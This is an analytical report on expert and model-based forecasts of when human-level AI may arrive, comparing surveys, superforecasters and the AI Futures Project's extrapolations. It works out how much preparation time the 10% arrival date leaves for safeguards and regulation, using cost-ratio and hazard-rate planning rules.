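Some critics think calibration and drift matter little because AI researchers can't forecast AI at all. Sandkühler and colleagues partly agree, describing their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report on the 2019 survey, calls forecasting in this field "extremely difficult", especially over long periods. Grace argues that because researchers disagree so much, their individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined forecast might still be good.

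*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives an example of that disagreement. In 2025, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. If AI solves one by then, the second group's Brier score will be 0.49, and if it doesn't, the first group's will be 0.66. Either way, a large group of experts will do much worse than if they had said 50%.

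The strongest outside evidence for the critics is a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. Grace and colleagues raised this finding in 2017 but gave a reason to hope that AI would be easier to predict. Single breakthroughs are hard to predict, but progress in fields like computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and some measures of AI performance show the same regularity. They added that many of their milestones were predicted to be reached within a decade, so others could check the forecasts.

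Levermore's check is the best answer so far, and it suggests that the experts had some skill, though not much. They beat random guessing and a constant 50%, and lengthening or shortening all their predicted waits by a fifth would have made their forecasts worse. Their score was 0.21. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Brundage (2018) gave himself 0.22 for his own AI predictions and called this only slightly better than chance. The two scores don't show who forecasts better, because the questions were different. Brundage found that he was most accurate in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from data, and less accurate when he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a topic seemed.

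This complicates the usual defence of the surveys, that no other source is clearly better. Extrapolating trends is at least competitive with surveys for tasks with a good measure of progress, such as coding. It is far less useful for HLMI, because nobody has a measure that covers every task or knows what score would count as arrival. The general public is probably not a better source. Portfolio.hu reports that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts, so if the experts have expected too little progress, the public has probably been further off.

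The record therefore supports using the surveys as one source, and trusting their forecasts for tasks a few years away more than their dates for HLMI. Levermore warns that skill at forecasting near-term tasks may not carry over to forecasting HLMI, and he found no evidence either way. He would like researchers, political pundits and professional forecasters to answer the same detailed questions so that their accuracy can be compared.

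## Do other forecasters put the 10% date earlier or later?

Other forecasters have put the 10% date both earlier and later than the ESPAI. The ESPAI's 2023 forecast, updated for the time since, puts the date for HLMI at about 2030. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting political and economic events, gave answers to a similar question that imply a 10% date of about 2039. In November 2026, a small group that models AI progress gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, so its 10% date can be no later than 2027.

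The superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. Rose Hadshar sets out the AI results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of more than 300 experts. The modellers belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave their individual forecasts in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Lifland and colleagues revised the group's view in November.

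| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Method | Milestone | 10% date | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Team debate with prizes | Nick Bostrom affirms AGI | about 2039 | about 2077 |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | Team debate with prizes | Nick Bostrom affirms AGI | about 2033 | about 2056 |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | Team debate with prizes | "Advanced AI" | about 2038 | 2060 |
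| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Survey with written reasons | Most panellists agree AGI exists | – | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Open to the public | "Weakly general" AI | – | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Open to the public | First general AI system | – | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Model plus judgement | Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 |
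| Halstead | August 2026 | Model plus judgement | Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Model plus judgement | Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Several extrapolations | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 or earlier | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Several extrapolations | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2027 or earlier | 35–65% before 2028 |

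The dates with "about" are straight-line estimates between published points, and the LEAP and Metaculus rows give medians only.

### Predicting someone else's verdict

The tournament's organisers asked about AGI's arrival indirectly, through the date by which Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller, would affirm that it exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. A straight line between the first two points reaches 10% in about 2039, and a curve that starts more slowly would reach it a few years later. The experts gave 3% by 2030 and 45.5% by 2050. Only five of them specialised in AI, and the median of those five for 2030 was 9%.

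The 169 participants put more work into their answers than ESPAI respondents do. They debated in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. The debate reduced the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question by 42%, but the standard deviation among the five AI specialists tripled.

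Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 1% figure predates the ESPAI's large shift towards earlier dates.

They also gave very different answers when the organisers asked about AGI directly in a survey after the tournament. The median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally deep transformation. If that chance builds up evenly, the 10% date is around 2060, two decades later than on the Bostrom question. The survey involved no teamwork or rewards for accuracy, and some of its answers were incoherent. For example, the median expert gave a 16% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so by 2100.

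LEAP also asks experts to predict their own panel's verdict. In one of its first surveys, in 2025, they read three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, in December 2030, as the closest to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average predictions were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario happening.

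That was a mistake, because a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but the first thinks there is no chance that a majority will choose it, and the second thinks there is a 23% chance. Similarly, an election candidate with an expected 55% of the vote may be 80% or 90% likely to win.

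Critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed this out in November 2025. They also noted that a panellist can pick a scenario as the closest of three without thinking that everything in it has happened. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert predicts 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to the world. Older summaries that give a "23% chance" of rapid progress still circulate, but that figure can't be converted into a point on an arrival-date curve.

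The institute's 2026 question about AGI is safer because experts answered it with a probability, the chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The unconditional median must be later than 2050, because the overall chance of agreement by then is only about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%. Similarly, the overall 10% date is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 12.5%, since 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.10. These calculations are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions.

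A panel could also take years to reach a majority on whether a system counts as AGI, so its verdict could come long after the system arrives. A planner worried about what the system can do would care about the arrival date.

### Extrapolating from current systems

The AI Futures Project starts from measurements of AI inside the companies that build it. Its August forecast was for an Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's simplest method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. If U₀ is the uplift today, U* the uplift at which the milestone arrives and d the number of months in which (uplift − 1) doubles, the wait in months is

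d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months. Those estimates put its arrival about 21 months away (5 × log₂ 19), in May 2028.

The formula's date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A study by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4 in an internal survey. An uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

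The full forecasts combine this method with two others, one based on the length of coding tasks AI can complete and one based on AI companies' revenue. Each author then adjusts the result. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because it seemed too confident. After these adjustments, the three authors' 10% dates fall within five months of each other, but their medians are more than two years apart and their 90% dates run from 2030 to 2070.

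The November revision brought the group's expected date for a higher bar, the Superhuman AI Researcher, forward to 2027. Lifland and colleagues tried several extrapolations. One, based on AI's growing "research taste", its skill at choosing what to work on, gives July or September 2027. Another, based on the uplift that employees report, gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that match METR's new estimate of Anthropic's pace, the median was February 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

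Much therefore depends on METR's estimate. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR plotted Anthropic's test scores for every model the company had built, including three better than any it had released, and found that the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for that figure from the public report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and one of its co-founders agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

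In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam disputes using test scores to predict performance in real work. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI reliably completing much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts assume. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the modellers' trends predict. Naam's data hardly cover Anthropic, which has released less detail, so his findings and METR's could both be correct. But METR measured progress on well-specified tests, and an AI that replaces researchers must also handle badly specified work. If Naam is right about the gap between tests and real work, the extrapolated dates are too early.

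Other close observers agree with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. That implies a 10% date of 2027 or earlier.

The group's own medians have changed a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that in December 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast to around 2030, because progress had been slower than in AI 2027, the scenario his group published that April. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it had moved to November 2027. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single revision.

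### Different events or different opinions?

Some of the differences in the table arise because the forecasters are predicting different milestones. A later date for a harder milestone doesn't mean that two groups disagree. But if one group gives the harder milestone an earlier date than another group gives the easier one, they must disagree.

The tournament defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a classic Atari game quickly. Hadshar judges this harder than Metaculus's question about weakly general AI and easier than its question about the first general system. On the day the tournament closed in October 2022, the Metaculus medians for those two questions were 2028 and 2040. A forecaster who shared Metaculus users' views would have dated "advanced AI" between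 them, but the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. This is fairly good evidence that both groups expected slower progress than Metaculus users, even allowing for the different definitions.

Metaculus forecasts have since moved further. In July 2026 the median date for the first general AI system was October 2032, while the median for weakly general AI was still in 2028, almost four years after the earlier forecast.

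A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 doesn't conflict with the ESPAI's latest median of 2042 for HLMI, since HLMI also covers all physical tasks, including plumbing and surgery. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher has also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined it as an AI that matches the best human researcher while being faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. The 2026 definition compares a company's AI with a whole team of the best researchers working without AI.

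Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which must at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is a better basis for comparison. LEAP's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is about as hard or slightly easier. The modellers' 35–65% chance before 2028 and LEAP's median of 2050 are therefore very different forecasts of nearly the same event.

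LEAP's experts also seem more cautious than the ESPAI's respondents, who gave an earlier median for HLMI even though it includes physical work. But the same ESPAI round has a median of 2098 for FAOL, and LEAP's experts seem less cautious when compared with that date.

The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The ESPAI forecasts assume no disruption, and since August the AI Futures Project has assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Some tournament participants, by contrast, cited wars, economic downturns and deliberate slowdowns as reasons for later dates. A planner who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival before 2028 would reduce the modellers' 35–65% to about 25–45%. Part of the gap also comes from timing, because LEAP's experts answered in spring 2026, months before METR's report.

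### Which source should a planner weight?

A forecast from thousands of researchers doesn't depend on one model or one set of friends, and LEAP adds economists and policy specialists who know about obstacles outside the laboratory. But this breadth may matter less than it seems. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared LEAP's professional groups on questions about AI progress, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than the roughly 20 expected by chance. A large panel also doesn't correct an error that most of its members share, and LEAP's median expert has recently underestimated progress.

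Superforecasters have the best general record, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a few years. Todd found that over the past 18 months they underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. Forecasters with good records also disagree. In January 2023 Samotsvety, another group of forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, compared with the tournament superforecasters' 1% three months earlier. Samotsvety used a different definition, which required a system to pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly capable person with access to experts, and ChatGPT had come out between the two forecasts. Still, the gap is too large for a planner to treat good forecasters' views as a single number.

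People close to current systems see evidence that others don't, such as the performance of unreleased models. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The modellers' record is similar. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. They graded their own work, but the result was unfavourable enough to be believable. People close to the field can also be skilled forecasters. Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which was written by a volunteer on that project.

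The main reason for caution is that the alarmed forecasters are not independent of each other. Mother Jones describes them as a small world, citing the marriage of METR's Ajeya Cotra and the researcher Paul Christiano. Kokotajlo partly based his estimate of the uplift doubling time on Lifland's opinion, and the whole group cites METR's redacted report as its biggest reason for revising. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

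A planner can combine sources by averaging their probabilities for each year, as the ESPAI's analysts do with respondents' answers, but giving each source its own weight. If the modellers' chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is taken as 50%, the middle of their range, a weight of 20% contributes 10 percentage points. That is enough to put the combined 10% date no later than 2027, even if every other source's probability is zero. The weight needed is 15% at the top of the modellers' range and 29% at the bottom.

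The median date is much less sensitive than the 10% date. If LEAP gets the other four-fifths of the weight, it contributes 0.8 × 40%, or 32 percentage points, by 2050. The modellers add at most 20 points by then, so the combined chance is around 50% and the median date is still close to 2050.

One-fifth is a reasonable weight for modellers with unusual access and a fair short-term record, even after a discount for redacted evidence and shared sources. A planner who also expects a deliberate slowdown would need to give them somewhat more weight to get the same 10% date. A late survey median alone therefore doesn't justify a later 10% date without an argument that the modellers deserve very little weight or that a slowdown is likely.

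## How many years of preparation does a 10% date leave?

A planner needs to know how likely a safeguard is to be ready before AI arrives. The 10% date gives that likelihood only for a safeguard that will be ready in that year. For any other year, the planner needs the rest of the probability curve.

### The chance of being too late

Let t be the date when work starts and L the lead time. If HLMI has not arrived by t, the chance that it arrives before the safeguard works is

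P(L) = [F(t + L) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

The earlier rule for updating a forecast after quiet years also applies to a start date. In this example, work starts in December 2026 and the forecast is the pooled 2023 one for HLMI. The curve from Sandkühler and colleagues reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, and Adamczewski's rerun reaches 20% in 2031.

1. The curve takes about four years from October 2023 to reach 10%. A little over three of those years have passed by December 2026, so F is about 8% and the remaining probability is 92%.
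2. With a five-year lead time, the safeguard is ready in December 2031, when F is about 20%. The chance of being late is (0.20 − 0.08) / 0.92, or about 13%.
3. With a twenty-year lead time, it is ready in December 2046, when F is about 49%. The chance is (0.49 − 0.08) / 0.92, or about 45%.
4. If the planner thinks the two lead times are equally likely, the chance is the average of the two results, 29%.

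It is better to average the chances than the lead times. A single lead time of 12.5 years gives about 31% instead of 29%, because each extra year adds a little less risk than the one before. The 29% averages two very different chances, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the work takes twenty years.

The FAOL curve gives much lower figures. It reaches 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051, so F is about 2.4% in December 2026, 6% five years later and 16.5% after twenty years. The chance of being late is then about 4% for the short lead time and 14% for the long one, averaging 9%. The same survey therefore supports either 29% or 9%, depending on whether the organisers asked about tasks or occupations.

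Newer forecasts imply a higher chance that safeguards will be late. Portfolio.hu reports a median of 2042 for the 2024 survey. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant until then, it is about 3.8%, so a safeguard that takes five years has an 18% chance of being late, and one that takes twenty years has a 54% chance. The 54% may be slightly too high, because the yearly chance in a pooled forecast tends to fall after the median. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. On that forecast, any safeguard that needs more than about a year has at least that chance of being late, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

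### How long do preparations take?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in August 2026, five years and three months later. Most duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start that month, but an amending law postponed them to December 2027. Duties for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law now start in August 2028.

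Even these figures leave out some of the work. The Commission had published a white paper on AI in February 2020, more than a year before the proposal. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations as the technology changed.

Replacing today's encryption is a good comparison because it also means preparing for a machine whose arrival date nobody knows, a quantum computer powerful enough to break that encryption. The US standards agency NIST asked for candidate replacements in December 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. Governments and companies must then replace the old encryption wherever they use it. The US government aims to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, about 19 years after NIST's call.

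Safety research has no comparable timetable. In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team the following May, so nobody tested whether four years was enough.

The table applies these lead times to work that starts in December 2026.

| Preparation | Lead time | Chance HLMI comes first | Chance FAOL comes first |
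|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 target for safety research | 4 years | 11% | 3% |
| AI Act, to enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 5.3 years | 14% | 4% |
| AI Act, to the first high-risk duties | 6.6 years | 17% | 5% |
| AI Act, to high-risk duties for regulated products | 7.3 years | 19% | 5% |
| Quantum-safe encryption, to finished standards | 7.7 years | 20% | 6% |
| Quantum-safe encryption, to the US replacement goal | 19 years | 43% | 14% |

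To keep the chance of being late at 10% on the HLMI curve, the work would have to finish in about three and a half years. Everything in the table takes longer. The times in the table aren't minimums, though, and a government that believed the danger was close might legislate much faster.

The 2023 survey also has some evidence about how long safety research might take. Sandkühler and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, which is one goal of safety research. Most respondents (61%) thought this unlikely or very unlikely. A related question asked whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. This is an easier standard to meet, since a single trustworthy system would be enough, and the median answer was an even chance. The pooled curve gives HLMI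 about a 44% chance of arriving by that year, so on these figures trustworthy explanations and HLMI are about equally likely to come first.

Respondents were less sure that the work needs an early start. AI Impacts showed them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable AI may pursue exactly the goal people gave it and cause harm they didn't intend. While 57% thought this problem harder than others in AI, only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today. Some may expect later researchers to make faster progress because they will have more advanced systems to study. Waiting is reasonable if the work can be done quickly, but much riskier if it takes twenty years.

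### Time lost before publication

The 2023 survey closed on 24 October 2023 and a preprint came out the following January, so people who followed the field had its dates within about three months. The peer-reviewed paper did not appear until October 2025, when its 10% date was about two years away. Adjusting for the two years that had passed without HLMI moves that date to around 2029.

The results of the 2024 round took longer to appear. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025, and they came out 21 months after researchers answered the questions. A planner who uses them in December 2026 is relying on two-year-old opinions.

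The delay adds to the lead time for anyone who waits for the survey before starting work. If the chance of AI arriving is a constant 2.9% a year, a safeguard that takes five years to build has about a 14% chance of not being ready in time if work starts at the time of the fieldwork. Starting 21 months later raises that chance to 18%, measured from the same date. Updating the forecast for years that pass without AI arriving corrects the dates but doesn't recover the lost preparation time.

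### Dangers before HLMI

HLMI is often the wrong deadline, because some dangers can come before it. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. The 2023 curve put the chance that HLMI had arrived by then at about 7%. Anyone who had used the 10% date for HLMI as the deadline for stronger cyber defences would have set it too late.

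Respondents also worry about many things that don't depend on HLMI. Portfolio.hu reports that in the 2024 round, 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Around 70% felt the same about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Fewer than half were worried about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

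If a danger appears D years before HLMI, a safeguard against it has D fewer years to become ready, so its chance of being late is P(L + D). With a five-year lead time and a danger that appears three years before HLMI, that chance rises from 13% to about 21%. Nobody has a good estimate of D for most dangers, so it is better to forecast each dangerous ability directly where possible.

The expert study of 24 AI risks mentioned earlier comes closer to this, because its panel never had to predict HLMI. IDM reports that the study also modelled the effect of cost-effective safeguards. In the model, the safeguards lowered every risk, but all 24 stayed above 5%, and five, including weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10%. A safeguard that is ready on time may therefore reduce a risk without removing it, but the calculation above measures only whether the safeguard is late.

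### If AI automates AI research

HLMI may also arrive sooner than the survey curve implies if AI takes over improving AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about this possibility in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

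Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. The concern most relevant to preparation time, raised in 17 interviews, is that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it, which Field and colleagues call adaptation lag. If progress runs twice as fast as the survey respondents assumed, ten years of their forecast progress will happen during a five-year preparation period, and the chance that preparation finishes too late rises from 13% to about 25%.

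Some lead times might shrink as well. An AI that speeds up research on AI capabilities could also speed up safety research. Legislatures are less likely to benefit, because much of the time needed for a law is spent on negotiation and on giving companies time to comply. Faster progress would therefore probably hurt legal preparations more than technical ones.

Outsiders may also learn late that AI can do AI research. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected AI companies to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The main reason was competition, because selling such a model also helps rivals. One interviewee argued that $100,000 of computing power could replace research work worth $1 million, which makes it costly to spend that power on customers. Others expected a public release because AI companies need revenue to attract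 investors. If companies keep these models to themselves, governments could lose months of preparation time without knowing it. Several interviewees wanted mandatory reporting for this reason, and some preferred it to fixed limits on what AI may do. They worried that a limit set too early would block useful work and that one set too late would have no effect.

The interviews are good evidence of how researchers reason, but weak evidence of how many share a given view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations. The first author alone developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted some of the answers into them.

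The interviewees also disagreed about the speed-up. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. In 16 interviews, people doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Computing power was the limit they discussed most often. Fifteen interviewees distinguished carrying out experiments from having good ideas, which many thought harder for AI. Only two dismissed self-improving AI altogether. People at the companies explain the disagreement by saying they have seen the progress first-hand, while sceptics point out that believers are more likely to join those companies and that investors reward big promises.

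Concern among senior people has since become more visible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the small Cybernews poll of October 2026, Playtech reports, 26.2% of researchers thought AI could already improve itself in this way, and another 21.4% expected it within two years. But 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years, so researchers still disagree about how much time remains.

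### From human-level to far superior AI

Some preparations don't need to work until AI is far better than people. Experts in several surveys have estimated how soon that would follow HLMI, and the table gives their median answers.

| Survey | What follows HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI that greatly surpasses every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
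| ESPAI 2016 | AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| ESPAI 2023 | AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Technology improves dramatically faster, for example ten times | 20% | 80% |

The estimated chance of far superior AI within two years of HLMI has stayed at 10%, even though the expected date of HLMI has moved a great deal. But groups differed widely in the oldest survey, by Müller and Bostrom. People at the conferences on general AI gave a 15% chance within two years and 90% within thirty, while the most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%.

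In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion: once AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely. Sandkühler and colleagues conclude that the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

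These answers put the chance of far superior AI at 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty, which implies a yearly chance of about 5% for the first two years and 2.9% after that. If work on a safeguard against such AI starts only when HLMI arrives and takes five years, there is about an 18% chance that the AI arrives before the safeguard is ready. Waiting for HLMI before starting is therefore risky, even for someone who expects a slow transition.

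Preparation that starts in December 2026 is much less likely to finish too late if the deadline is far superior AI rather than HLMI. If preparation takes five years, the chance that far superior AI arrives before it is finished is about 1%, compared with 13% for HLMI. If it takes twenty years, the chances are about 13% and 45%. To calculate the figures for far superior AI, we multiply the probability that HLMI arrives in each year by the chance that far superior AI follows in the time left, then add up the results.

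Those low figures are based on the assumption that the gap after HLMI is the same length whether HLMI comes early or late. If automated AI research brings HLMI early, the figures are too low, because the same process would probably continue and make the gap shorter than if HLMI came late.

### Does slow adoption leave more time?

The opposite view is that HLMI is too early a deadline, because the survey's dates are for when it becomes feasible, not when companies will adopt it. Companies have to buy the machines, reorganise around them and satisfy regulators, and manufacturers have to build robots for physical work. Portfolio.hu reports that experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. Both figures are for assistance, which is far less than replacing workers.

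One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that he expected gradual, visible change from self-improving AI, and that people are wrong to expect it to suddenly start working one day. If he is right, governments will see some of the effects while they can still respond.

If harm begins only A years after HLMI becomes feasible, a safeguard with a lead time of L years has a P(L − A) chance of being late. If adoption takes ten years, a safeguard with a twenty-year lead time has about a 25% chance of being late instead of 45%, and one with a five-year lead time will be ready even if HLMI becomes feasible tomorrow. The ten years are only an assumption, and HLMI might spread faster than earlier technologies because its definition requires it to be cheaper than human workers at every task.

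The extra time is most plausible for harms that grow with use, such as mass unemployment. A government could expand retraining schemes or introduce new forms of income support while employers adopt the technology. Extra time is much less plausible for cyberattacks or engineered viruses, because one capable group can do great damage without waiting for others to adopt the technology. Adoption may be fastest in AI research, because the company that builds a system can use it to develop the next one without first finding customers.

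## When is the 10% date the right one to plan for?

Under the pooled 2023 forecast, a safeguard finished in 2027 will probably be ready years before the AI it guards against arrives, while one finished in 2047 has an even chance of being too late. To choose between these dates, a planner has to compare the consequences of finishing too early with those of finishing too late.

### Early years and late years

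Suppose that each year a safeguard is ready before HLMI arrives costs a, which covers staff, maintenance and any useful activity the safeguard restricts. Each year that HLMI exists without the safeguard costs b. A planner who has picked a readiness date can then ask whether to push it back by a year. The delay saves a if HLMI still hasn't arrived, which has probability 1 − F, and costs b if it has, which has probability F. The best date is the one where these balance:

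a × (1 − F) = b × F, so F = a / (a + b)

Business schools teach the same rule as the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller must weigh unsold copies against lost sales.

The 10% date is the right one to plan for when being a year late costs nine times as much as being a year early. Take a safeguard that costs $10 million a year to keep ready and prevents $90 million of damage a year once HLMI exists. Delaying it from 2027 to 2028 saves an expected $9 million (90% of $10 million) and adds an expected $9 million in damage (10% of $90 million). Delaying it another year saves about $8.7 million and adds about $11.3 million in damage, so the planner should have it ready in 2027 or 2028.

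| Cost of a late year compared with an early year | Target probability | HLMI, 2023 forecast | HLMI, updated to December 2026 | FAOL, 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times | 5% | 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| 9 times | 10% | 2027 | 2030 | 2037 |
| 4 times | 20% | 2031 | 2034 | 2051 |
| Equal | 50% | 2047 | 2050–2055 | 2116 |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 10% and 50% dates in the two forecast columns, and the 20% dates come from Adamczewski's rerun. The 5% dates and the updated column are estimates that assume a steady yearly chance between the known points. The updated column is the right one for someone choosing a date in December 2026, because three years have passed without HLMI.

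The rule uses only one point on the curve. Two planners who agree on the costs and on the chance of HLMI by 2030 can therefore choose the same date even if they disagree completely about 2100.

The calculation is often more useful in reverse, starting from the date a safeguard will be ready and finding how bad lateness must be to justify that date. A safeguard that takes five years and starts in December 2026 has about a 13% chance of being late, so its readiness date is ideal if being a year late is about seven times as bad as being a year early (0.87 / 0.13). If lateness is worse than that, the work should have started sooner, and the planner can only try to speed it up. For a safeguard that takes twenty years, the chance of being late is 45%, and the date is ideal if lateness is only 1.2 times as bad. So anyone who thinks being late is even moderately worse than being early should already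 have started the slowest preparations.

### A loss that happens once

The cost-ratio rule assumes that harm builds up year by year, as it does with cybercrime, where every year without better defences brings more losses. The rule doesn't suit a disaster that happens once and can't be reversed, such as people permanently losing control of AI. A safeguard that comes a month late may then be no more useful than one that comes ten years late.

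Suppose instead that being late brings a single fixed loss L, however late the safeguard is. (Here L is a loss, not a lead time.) If HLMI hasn't arrived, putting off readiness for another year saves a but adds a chance h, the hazard rate for that year, of losing L. Waiting is cheaper while h × L is less than a. The safeguard should therefore be finished before the yearly chance of arrival rises to

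h = a / L

For example, if the loss is 50 times the yearly cost of readiness, the threshold is 2% a year. The formula doesn't include the cumulative chance F, so the 10% date has no special importance.

The formula gives a date only if the yearly chance starts below a / L and later rises past it. If the yearly chance is flat, the comparison comes out the same every year, so the safeguard is worth having either immediately or never. If the yearly chance is falling, the time to stop paying for the safeguard is the year the chance drops below a / L, because the upkeep then costs more than the protection is worth.

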